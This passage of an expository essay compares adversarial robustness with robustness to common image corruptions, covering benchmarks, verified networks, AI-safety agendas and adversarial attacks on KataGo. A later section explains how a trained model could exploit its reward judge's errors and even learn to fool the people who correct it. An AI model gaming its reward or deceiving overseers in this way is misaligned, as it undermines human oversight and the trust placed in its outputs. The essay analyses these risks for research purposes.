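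Here $c$ is a corruption drawn from a set $C$, ideally with its real-world frequency. The probability is the share of pictures that the model $f$ still labels correctly. Adversarial robustness uses the worst change in a set instead of this average over changes.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares each model with AlexNet, a network from 2012. If $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

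$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mean corruption error is the average of a model's corruption errors over all 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100, and lower is better. A second version, the relative score, first subtracts each model's error rate on clean pictures. Suppose AlexNet gets 44% of clean pictures and 80% of foggy ones wrong, while a newer model gets 24% and 60% wrong. The newer model's corruption error for fog is 75, but its relative score is 100 because fog raises both models' error rates by 36 percentage points.

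The real results were similar. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, scored 76.7 on the first measure and 105.0 on the second. It made fewer mistakes than AlexNet on spoiled pictures because it was more accurate overall, but it lost slightly more accuracy than AlexNet going from clean pictures to spoiled ones. Some larger networks did improve on both measures, such as ResNeXt-101, which scored 62.2 and 80.1.

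*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports a flaw in the benchmark. The public files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so every corruption also includes a little compression. One network trained on noise was 57% accurate when the researchers added severe Gaussian noise themselves, but 10% accurate on the public files with the same noise, though people can hardly see the difference between the two sets of pictures. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

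### Photographs chosen because a classifier fails

In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built a test set called ImageNet-A from unaltered photographs. They downloaded pictures of 200 ImageNet classes from sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr, then ran two versions of ResNet-50 on them. They deleted a picture if either network labelled any of ten crops correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. A second filter limited how often the same misclassification could appear, and graduate students picked clear pictures from what was left. These steps reduced the dragonfly photographs from 81,413 to 8,925, then to 1,452, and finally to 80.

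The finished set has 7,500 photographs, and the researchers estimated that people label about 90% of them correctly. A newly trained ResNet-50 classified only 2.17% correctly, which is unsurprising after such a filter, but DenseNet-121, which had played no part in the selection, also got only about 2%. The networks seemed to share some misleading associations, such as snow with shovels or hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. A classifier labelled different frames of one swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

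The name "natural adversarial examples" is open to objection. The paper quotes OpenAI's definition, which requires an input that an attacker "intentionally designed" to cause a mistake, and nobody designed these photographs to do that. They don't meet the narrower definition either, because they are not altered versions of pictures that the model classified correctly. The argument for the name is that the photographs were selected because they cause errors. The paper says that real images may be "chosen adversarially", and its filter searches a collection of photographs for errors and keeps the ones it finds, much as a gradient attack searches pixel values. In Gilmer and colleagues' test set attack, someone similarly submits unmodified pictures until the model misclassifies one.

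That argument is strongest for ResNet-50. Nobody searched for DenseNet-121's errors, so for that model ImageNet-A is just a set of hard photographs. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) and the original paper both call the pictures "adversarially filtered examples", which at least makes clear that they are ordinary photographs selected adversarially.

Later papers used the name for tests both less and more like an attack. *NaturalBench* (2024), a test of models that answer questions about pictures, calls its questions "natural adversarial samples" although it neither alters anything nor targets a particular model. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) includes ImageNet-A among its "natural adversarial" tests, but also pictures that an image generator made from prompts such as "two green dogs wearing clothes stretching on a foggy day". A genetic algorithm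 evolved those prompts to cause as many errors as possible, so this way of choosing inputs is much closer to an attack than to collecting natural photographs.

### Do the two kinds of robustness improve together?

The early evidence, all from 2019, is mixed. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested adversarial logit pairing, a defence that attackers had already bypassed, on a smaller version of a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P. The benchmark measures how often a model's answer changes across a sequence of slightly different frames, such as a picture sliding sideways one pixel at a time. The defence cut the rate of changed answers by 41%.

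So a defence that had failed against attackers still made a model's answers more consistent under ordinary changes to a picture. But ImageNet-P measures how consistent the answers are, whether or not they are right, so the result does not show that the model became more accurate on blurred or noisy pictures.

Ford and colleagues argued for a closer connection. Take a linear classifier and a picture it labels correctly, and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. If a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies are misclassified, the nearest error lies at a distance of

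$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1% that number is −2.33, so with $\sigma=0.1$ the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noisy copies themselves are much further away. In a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 pixel values, noise of this strength moves the picture by about $0.1\sqrt{3072}=5.54$. A model that fails on one noisy copy in a hundred therefore has an adversarial example more than 20 times closer than the noise.

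Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, using a gradient search to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For most images, this distance was close to the linear prediction. They concluded that adversarial examples are about as near as the models' errors on noisy images would lead one to expect, and need no special explanation.

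They also applied a theorem about Gaussian distributions that holds for any classifier. If a classifier's error rate in Gaussian noise is below one half, the theorem limits how far the typical noisy picture can be from the nearest error. Researchers can move errors beyond that limit only by reducing the error rate in noise. The theorem applies only to pictures that already contain Gaussian noise, so it doesn't cover clean pictures or corruptions such as fog.

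In their own tests, adversarial training, which trains a model on worst-case small changes to its inputs, improved a CIFAR-10 model's overall score on the corruption benchmark. Compared with training on random Gaussian noise, it helped more with blur and less with noise. But the adversarially trained model did worse than the ordinary one on fog and on loss of contrast. At the most severe loss of contrast, it was 55.3% accurate and the ordinary model was 85.7% accurate.

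Laugros and colleagues concluded the opposite, that the two kinds of robustness are independent. They trained ResNet-18 networks on five broad classes of ImageNet pictures, such as birds and dogs, and tested them on ten common changes. They scored each model by dividing its accuracy on changed pictures by its accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means no loss.

| Change | Ordinary training | Training on a many-step gradient attack |
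|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Loss of contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Sideways or vertical shift | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Average of all ten changes | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The averages are equal because large gains on noise and blur cancel losses elsewhere, the same pattern that Ford and colleagues found. The word "independent" describes only the average, which depends on what the test includes. Laugros and colleagues kept one kind of noise and one kind of blur, because a network that learns to handle one kind also handles the others. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur. Counting their noise score three times and their blur score four times, to match, gives an average of 0.88 for the adversarially trained network and 0.83 for the ordinary one. The same measurements then look like evidence that defending against attacks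 helps with corruption in general.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial training did not help on ImageNet-A, where accuracy fell from 2.17% to 1.68%. The difference is only about 37 photographs, and accuracy was already so close to zero that it had little room to fall.

### Newer models

Most recent tests involve models that take both pictures and text. These models still make errors on degraded pictures, though how many depends on the task. *Response Wide Shut* (2025) found them fairly robust to many common corruptions, presumably because their training data contain plenty of them. *Losing the Plot* (2025) found larger losses when models had to read charts. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 45% under severe motion blur and 51% under severe defocus blur, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy was 88% before distortion, lost little under JPEG compression. Some of the distorted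 charts were almost unreadable for people too. Both companies have since released newer models. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found the models it tested especially sensitive to spatial changes and to resampling, which happens whenever software resizes a picture.

Many of these systems process images with CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Researchers have produced "robust CLIP" versions by fine-tuning it on images with worst-case small changes. Jia and colleagues compared 22 models, including six of these versions and ordinary CLIP. Robust CLIP was 34.17% accurate on ImageNet-A and 31.6% accurate on photographs of objects with misleading labels stuck to them. Both figures were lower than ordinary CLIP's, although the two did about equally well on standard ImageNet pictures. SigLIP2, a newer family of models, did best in nearly every test. The six robust models may differ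 from the three original CLIP models in other ways, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole gap. Still, the result agrees with the small drop from 2019, and these scores are far enough from zero for a drop to be informative.

Adversarial training does help against the attacks it is meant for. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) replaced LLaVA's CLIP image encoder with one adversarially trained on a much larger scale. Under strong attacks, LLaVA's accuracy in answering questions about pictures was on average 11.7% higher than with earlier robust versions of CLIP.

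They also found a defence that needs less computation, which is to apply strong random transformations to a picture before giving it to an ordinary model. This raised performance under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. The attacker in this test knew the model but didn't know that the pictures would be transformed. Random resizing and padding, an older defence, failed once attackers took it into account, so the result is little evidence that the new defence would work against an attacker who expects it.

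### Reports of "improved robustness"

Laugros and colleagues also tested whether training on ordinary changes protects a model from attack. Training a network on all ten of their common changes raised its average score on them from 0.85 to 0.97. They then attacked the network with full access to its workings. It scored 0.02 against the one-step gradient method, the same as an ordinary network, and 0.01 against a many-step version, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network.

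A paper about this network could truthfully claim "improved robustness". A reader who knows the word from security research might think this means the network resists attacks, and if the paper tested only blur and noise, it would have no attack results to correct that impression. Conversely, an engineer might assume that an adversarially trained model can handle fog and install it in a camera that often has to work in it.

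Laugros and colleagues avoided the problem by naming the change every time they used the word "robustness". Tamponi and colleagues, writing about European standards, likewise ask anyone who assesses a system to state which aspect of its performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. Some recent papers do specify the kind of change they study. *AR2* (2025) has "common corruptions" in its full title, and *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) states that it follows the common-corruptions tradition "rather than the adversarial setting".

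*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) tests adversarially trained models on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and reports that its own method improves what it calls "natural robustness" by 0.57%. That gain is over other adversarially trained models, so it does not show whether adversarial training itself improved performance on corrupted pictures.

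Researchers sometimes use the language of attack for pictures that no attacker has altered. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) includes tests on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-R, a collection of 30,000 paintings, sketches, embroideries and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects. For the artworks, it reports how much accuracy models lose compared with ordinary photographs, and calls this loss an "attack success rate".

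## Verified neural networks: robustness described as safety

Researchers in formal verification, a branch of computer science, prove that a program meets a stated requirement instead of only testing it on examples. When some of them began studying adversarial examples, they described a network that resists small changes to its inputs as "safe". Their field had used the word since the 1970s in a technical sense that does not involve injury.

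### Something that must not happen

According to Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977), proving a program correct requires proving two kinds of property. A safety property "states that something will not happen", and a liveness property states that something eventually will happen. Computer scientists often paraphrase a safety property as "nothing bad happens", where "bad" means only "forbidden by the requirement".

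Suppose two programs share a printer. "Their pages never get mixed up" is a safety property, and "the printer eventually finishes every document" is a liveness property. Violating the safety property hurts nobody, and a printer that never prints anything satisfies it. Intent is also irrelevant, because a proof that covers every order in which the two programs might run holds whether chance or a malicious user produced the order.

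Resistance to small changes fits this pattern. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, call a network $N$ $\delta$-locally robust at an input $x$ if

$$N(x')=N(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\delta$$

Here $N(x)$ is the label the network gives to $x$, and each entry of $x'$ may differ from the same entry of $x$ by at most $\delta$. The label must not change. An attacker looks for one $x'$ that changes it, while a verifier has to show that there is none. The definition does not depend on the correct label, so a network that mislabels $x$ can still be locally robust there.

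### Image classifiers

Ideally, an image classifier would label every picture as a person would, but nobody has a formula for that requirement. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) replaced it with one they could state. The user chooses a picture, a region of similar pictures that a person would certainly label the same way, and a set of manipulations that represent changes such as scratches or a different camera angle. The network is "safe" for that picture if applying the manipulations within the region never changes the label. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains this use of "safety" as "pointwise (or local) robustness".

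Their tool, DLV, moves through the region in fixed steps and checks the label after each one. It then repeats the search in deeper layers of the network with finer steps. They ran it on a laptop, on networks of different sizes. The smallest had 600,810 parameters and classified handwritten digits, and the largest, VGG16, had 138 million and sorted photographs into 1,000 classes.

To keep the search manageable, the tool changes only some of the values inside a layer. The first layer of the digit network has 21,632 values, and changing fewer than 100 of them was enough to change the label of most digits tested. When at most 40 changes were allowed, the tool could check the whole network and report it safe. With VGG16, 6,346 changes in the second layer changed the label of one street sign to "bird house". The tool reported a second sign safe for 20,000 changes, which is about 0.6% of that layer's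 values.

They also tested a network trained on German traffic signs. In about 20 minutes, the tool altered a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30, with a confidence of 0.79. The tool took seconds to make the network classify a limit of 80 as a limit of 30, with a confidence of 0.99.

A much smaller network, which classified points as lying above or below a curve, shows how much the result depends on the chosen manipulations. Huang and colleagues took a square around one point and checked eight other points in it. All eight had the same label as the centre, so the network counted as safe with respect to those manipulations, although some points elsewhere in the square had the opposite label. A finer search in the next layer found one of those points.

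Huang and colleagues prove that the result extends to the whole region only if the steps are small enough that no change of label between two points goes undetected. They concede that computing such steps is impractical for large networks, but add that digital pictures have a finite number of possible pixel values, so a search with ever smaller steps would eventually rule out every error. Katz and colleagues object that, until then, a result of "safe" assumes that the checked points represent all the others. Their own method leaves no gaps between points, but they demonstrated it on networks with only 300 nodes of the kind that makes verification hard. Huang and colleagues reply that their digit network has 630,016 such nodes.

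### Aircraft that must not collide

The networks Katz and colleagues checked were prototypes for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which they feared was too large for certified aircraft hardware. 45 small networks could replace the table and take up less than three megabytes. Each network takes in the distance, direction and heading of another aircraft and the speeds of both aircraft, then scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

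Earlier versions of the system had gone through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation cannot rule out a bad answer in a case it didn't try. Katz and colleagues wanted to cover every input in a stated range. This is difficult because each network has 300 ReLU nodes, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If it is known which nodes pass on their values and which output zero, the network is linear, and a standard algorithm called simplex can determine whether any input breaks the requirement. But 300 nodes have $2^{300}$ possible combinations, or about $10^{90}$.

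Reluplex avoids trying every combination of active and inactive nodes. It lets a node temporarily hold a value that breaks the ReLU rule, then repairs such nodes one at a time. If a node keeps needing repair, the program considers its two cases separately. Often, only about 10% of the nodes had to be split in this way.

Katz and colleagues checked ten requirements. In the table, requirements of the same kind share a row.

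| Requirement | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and straight ahead (two versions) | 42 for each | Proved for all |
| A strong turn away from a nearby aircraft (two versions) | 1 for each | Proved |
| "Clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away (two versions) | 1 for each | Proved |
| A good enough score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
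| "Clear of conflict" never scored worst under similar conditions | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| No strong turn when the aircraft are far apart in height | 1 | No answer in time |
| After "weak left", with a large difference in height, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The 35 failures were acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The failure in the last row was a real fault, which simulations had also revealed, and the plan was to retrain the network. Proving one requirement for a single network took 50 hours. There is also a small doubt about the proofs, because the program rounds numbers as it calculates, and Katz and colleagues say their checks on rounding error do not guarantee a correct result.

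All ten are safety properties in Lamport's sense, but only some concern danger. For example, a network that advises an unnecessary turn away from a distant aircraft is annoying but not dangerous.

Katz and colleagues then tested one network for local robustness at five arbitrarily chosen inputs. At three of them, no change of up to 0.1 altered the advice. At the other two, the smallest change that altered it was between 0.025 and 0.05. They call adversarial robustness "a safety consideration", but the network fails this test if its advice changes at all. A switch from "strong right" to "clear of conflict", which might cause a collision, counts the same as a switch from "weak left" to "strong left", which might make no difference.

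The requirements for the collision-avoidance networks could describe dangerous situations because the networks' inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can write "closer than 1,800 feet and straight ahead" as a range of numbers. No such range describes the pictures that contain a pedestrian, so verifiers of image classifiers usually have to check local robustness instead.

### The maximum safe radius

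A researcher can ask how large a change to an input may become before the label can flip, instead of choosing a size of change and asking whether the network is safe. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) call this limit the maximum safe radius, which is the distance from the input to the nearest adversarial example.

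For example, a classifier with two inputs, $a$ and $b$, might answer "yes" when the score $3a+4b-3$ is above zero. At $a=b=0.6$ the score is 1.2. It falls fastest when $a$ and $b$ decrease in the ratio 3 to 4, dropping by 5 for each unit of Euclidean distance. The nearest "no" is therefore $1.2/5=0.24$ away, at $a=0.456$ and $b=0.408$, and this distance is the maximum safe radius.

In a large network, researchers usually can't calculate the radius exactly, so they find upper and lower bounds for it. In the example, an attacker who lowers only $a$ has to move it by 0.4, so the radius is at most 0.4. A proof that the score never changes by more than 6 per unit of distance shows that the radius is at least $1.2/6=0.2$. Better attacks and proofs would narrow the gap between these bounds. Wu and colleagues use the same reasoning, combining a proven limit on how fast the network's output can change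 with a grid of test points close enough together for that limit to cover the inputs between them.

In one example, a network classified an image of a traffic sign as "go right or straight". Changing the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.88 made the network classify it as "go left or straight", so the maximum safe radius for that image is at most 0.88.

### What "safe" leaves out

A proof that a sign classifier is "safe" within a radius of 0.5 does not show that the car will behave well on the road, as an engineer might expect from the word. Like the certificates discussed earlier, the proof may not cover a barely visible change. Brightening every colour value of a 32-by-32 picture by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it by about 0.55, just outside the radius. The proof also covers only the signs in the test pictures. And even if the classifier identifies every sign correctly, the steering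 program that uses its output can have a fault of its own.

The wording of the papers adds to the confusion. Huang and colleagues open with the harm self-driving cars could do, and argue that a decision is safe if the learned component behaves correctly. Their definition requires only that a label stay the same. Wu and colleagues warn that a misread sign could send a vehicle into oncoming traffic, though they call their example "somewhat artificial" because a real controller would also use other sensors. So a car may remain safe when its classifier is "unsafe", and the reverse can also happen.

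The same gap exists for requirements that do concern danger. One version of the requirement in the first row of the table covers aircraft flying almost directly at each other, 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart, at speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second. If they were at the same height, they would close at about 1,940 feet per second and meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the aircraft's heading by 3 degrees per second, so it would turn less than 3 degrees before they met. The proof shows that the network will not advise "clear of conflict", but not that its advice would prevent the collision. Katz and colleagues leave that for later work, and suggest combining Reluplex with an existing analysis that looks for situations in which collisions cannot occur.

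### The case for the word

Verification researchers can reply that their claims are precise. A claim that a network is "safe for input $x$ and region $\eta$" specifies both, and readers in the field know that a safety property is a statement that some event never occurs. The usage is also older than adversarial examples, so these researchers did not borrow it to make their work sound more important.

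A valid proof covers every input in the stated set, whether the change came from an attacker, a faulty sensor or a speck of dust, so there is also no need to sort failures by intent. Tests are less general, since a network that withstands random noise can still fail against an attacker. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) nevertheless report in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* that researchers use verification for deliberate attacks and testing for random corruption. They add that existing research often treats robustness and security as equivalent.

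That division has a practical reason. The moderate random noise in the earlier CIFAR-10 example moved a picture by 5.54, more than six times the distance that was enough to change the traffic sign. A proof for a small radius covers any change within that radius, whether it comes from chance or an attacker. Most of the blur, noise and weather that affect a camera's pictures fall outside the radius. The proof doesn't cover attacks outside it either, which is one reason why Cullen and colleagues deny that certificates amount to security.

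### What verification reaches now

By 2025, verification researchers themselves distinguished several meanings of "safety". *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, divides definitions of safety into three groups. One concerns the state of a system, for example that a drone must not hit the ceiling. Another concerns adversaries, and the report places the verification of neural networks in this group. The last concerns people, who may see a system as unsafe even if it meets the other definitions.

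According to the report, the many existing verification tools give real guarantees but have serious trouble with large networks. They often cannot handle requirements about what an input means, because nobody can write these as formulas. The report also describes many robustness methods as working with narrow and artificial threat models, and contrasts the usual limits on pixel changes with rain, fog and objects that people have altered. Statistical verification suits uncertain models better, but it gives only a probability. Engineers can instead monitor a system while it runs, but then they usually have no correct answer to compare its output with.

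The traditional approach for control systems was to prove that a machine stays within a set of safe states under normal conditions. Such proofs are difficult when neural networks interpret camera images, and the report calls for new ways to certify systems that closely link perception and control, such as a camera-guided aircraft autopilot.

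## Research agendas and grant programmes: adversarial robustness inside and outside AI safety

Verification researchers took the word "safety" from an older branch of computer science. People who list AI-safety problems or fund safety projects have had to decide for themselves what the word covers, and they have disagreed about whether it includes adversarial robustness.

### Three lists of problems

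*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is about accidents, meaning "unintended and harmful behavior" that comes from poor design. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot that fails without anyone wanting it to. The robot might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, or throw away a lost phone. It might cover a mess with something it can't see through, because its designers reward it for seeing no mess. It might try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet, or bring habits learned in the office to a factory floor where they are dangerous.

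Near its end, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists security as a related topic, alongside privacy and fairness. It describes security as the question of what "a malicious adversary" can do to a machine-learning system, and a footnote gives the example of a criminal who fools a face-recognition system. Amodei and colleagues strongly supported such research but left it out of their five problems. On their definition, it is a safety problem if snow makes a car misread a sign, but a sticker designed to cause the same error falls under the neighbouring field of security.

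Adversarial examples appear in the main text, though, under reward hacking. The robot's designers can't write a formula for "the office is clean", so they might train a neural network to judge whether it is. Amodei and colleagues warned that such a network could be vulnerable to adversarial examples, and suggested adversarial training as a partial remedy. Adversarial training, which counts as security when it protects a face recogniser from a criminal, therefore counts as safety here because it protects the reward from a robot optimising for it.

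Two of the six authors, Jacob Steinhardt and John Schulman, also worked on a later list of research problems that treats defence against attackers as part of safety. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defines its subject as research "aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term and rare risks. It divides this research into robustness, monitoring, alignment (giving systems the right goals) and systemic safety (reducing risks from the setting in which people use them). Under robustness, it discusses both freak events, such as the 2010 Flash Crash, when automated trading briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off share prices, and "carefully crafted and deceptive threats".

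This definition classifies research by what it is useful for, regardless of what causes a failure. A malware detector that resists evasion qualifies because people can rely on it more. So does a program that finds and repairs insecure code, which Hendrycks and colleagues list under systemic safety even though the code may have nothing to do with machine learning. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) compares the two agendas and attributes the later one's wider scope to monitoring and systemic effects. For researchers who defend image classifiers, the more important change was that their work had moved from the list of neighbouring fields into the main text.

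Like Gilmer and colleagues, Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to look beyond small changes, and encouraged them to consider visible attacks and kinds of attack the defender has not encountered. They also hoped that models built to withstand the worst case would cope better with rare accidents, but the tests on corrupted pictures give only mixed support for this.

*Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of briefs for policymakers that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) began in 2021, reaches a similar result in a different way. The series' overview divides AI safety into robustness, assurance (whether people can analyse and understand a system) and specification (whether it does what its designers intended). A robust system "continues to operate within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings". The brief on adversarial examples presents them as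 an especially difficult kind of unfamiliar input. A classifier trained on cats and dogs will fail on a fish, and CSET adds that people can't always guess which inputs will be unfamiliar to a model.

A policymaker who reads this learns that attacks and unexpected inputs are one problem. That is a reasonable way to explain why an image classifier labelled a panda as a gibbon, but it is less helpful for deciding what to test. Testers can collect pictures of fish, fog and snow before a system goes into use, but last year's attacks are a poor guide to next year's because attackers can respond to the defence.

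### When training does the searching

The strongest reason for counting adversarial robustness as safety applies even when no criminals are involved. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from FAR AI, an AI-safety research nonprofit founded in 2022, sets it out. Many plans for aligning a powerful system use a second system to help train or check it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare pairs of answers, a judge model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the main model trains to get high scores from the judge.

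The judge makes mistakes, and the training can be written so as to show what happens to them:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\,r(y)+e(y)\,\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the main model with parameters $\theta$, and $y$ is an answer it produces. $r(y)$ is how good the answer really is, and $e(y)$ is how much the judge overrates it. The judge gives only their sum, so training rewards an increase in $e$ as much as an equal increase in $r$.

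Suppose a judge rates answers from 0 to 10, and the best honest answers earn 8. It rates almost everything correctly, but one answer in 10,000 is worthless and gets a 10. Someone who draws ten answers at random and keeps the highest-rated has about a 0.1% chance of keeping a worthless one. With 100,000 answers, the chance is over 99.99%. Real training usually needs fewer tries to find such answers, because each round makes highly rated kinds of answer more common in the next.

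This is the same problem as in the bracket example, except that a judge replaces the strength model. FAR AI notes that the "adversary" may be just stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time. Hendrycks and colleagues had made the same connection in their section on alignment, writing that learned reward functions must be adversarially robust and that people should test them regularly for loopholes.

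How much this matters depends on how developers use the second system. FAR AI rated the risk of exploitation as high when the second system's scores directly train the main model, and as low to medium when the main model only imitates human examples or when people use the second system only to audit a finished model. It describes these ratings as subjective. If developers respond to a failed audit by changing the training settings and trying again, they select for models that pass, whether or not those models are sound.

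One reply is that people can watch the main model and correct the judge when mistakes appear. FAR AI accepts that this helps, but fears that the main model may find errors faster than people can fix them, or may learn to fool the people as well. Another reply is that better systems will make fewer exploitable mistakes. FAR AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that nobody ever would. Its bar for "solved" was low, since an attacker could still trick a system into a somewhat bad trade as long as nobody could exploit it to cause a catastrophe.

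### A weak player that beats KataGo

Part of the evidence against the second reply comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones and capture each other's by surrounding them. KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, and far better than any human. It learned by playing against itself, and searches possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions the program examines.

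In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could test KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters, and during a game it could only place stones or pass. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After training with 0.13% of KataGo's training budget, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

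The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than the best human players. Against the unpatched version at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was usually above 99% for most of the game, often until the move before it lost the ring.

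The adversary loses to amateur Go players. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the ring trick from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer.

These are adversarial examples only in the broad sense, because the adversary doesn't make a small change to a position that KataGo handled well. Another group had tried something closer to a small change, adding two stones to the board to make KataGo play badly. Wang and colleagues objected that someone who could force an opponent's moves would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign. Gilmer and colleagues had made a similar objection about altering stop signs, since an attacker could knock the sign down instead.

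From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions with a ring. The original adversary soon stopped winning against versions that used even a little search, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they trained KataGo and an adversary against each other in nine alternating rounds. For the other, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network.

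| Defence | How the new adversary wins | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, against the last adversary of the series | A ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
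| Nine rounds, against an adversary trained separately | A long ring | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | A ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary won only 4% of games when the defended program used 4,096 visits. Defending against a fixed attack also took relatively little computing. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work. But the old weakness kept returning in slightly different forms that a person who understood the first one could easily have handled.

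They also had to decide what "robust" means for a Go program, because Go has no obvious limit on the size of a change. They chose three requirements: the program should not make game-losing mistakes that a human would avoid, an adversary that beats it should take a lot of computation to train, and extra search during play should help it overcome its weaknesses.

The results support the premise that very capable systems can have errors that attackers can find with few resources. Go should be a favourable case for the defender, because resisting an opponent is the purpose of the game. The nine-round experiment also resembles the race between a main model and the people who keep correcting its judge, and in Go the corrections did not catch up with the attacks.

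The experiments are weaker evidence for the rest of FAR AI's argument, because KataGo was playing rather than judging and the researchers trained the adversary to beat it. A model trained on a judge's scores can earn them by giving good answers, so whether it ends up exploiting the judge's mistakes depends on whether that is easier to learn than answering well. KataGo's own training, for example, rewarded winning for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor, but both players were versions of KataGo, and the weakness to rings remained. The adversary found that weakness by playing repeatedly against an opponent that stayed fixed. A judge that nobody updates is also fixed, so updating it is a more useful precaution than the Go results alone might suggest.

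### Two American funders

In February 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a programme it ran with the philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A learning-enabled system is one with machine-learning components, such as a self-driving car. NSF (2023) explained in a webinar announcement for applicants that safety requires systems to be "robust to extreme events" and people to monitor them for unsafe behaviour. These requirements are close to the first two headings of Hendrycks and colleagues, but they leave out attackers. As Qi and colleagues point out, the call excluded "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries".

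Qi and colleagues contrast the NSF programme with Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme at DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. GARD funded defences against adversarial attacks, which Qi and colleagues describe as AI security. DARPA's title thus uses "robustness" for the work that NSF excluded from what it called "robust". For example, a team could apply to NSF to make a car's camera cope with snow, but not to protect the same camera from a sticker computed to fool it.

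It is harder to tell whether research on judges was eligible. A proposal to find and repair errors in a judge that training might exploit involves no human enemy, so it should have been eligible as work on accidents if problems are classified by cause. But if the applicants called the training process an "adversary", as FAR AI does, a reviewer could have read the exclusion as covering the proposal, so the choice of word might have decided whether the same experiments were in scope.

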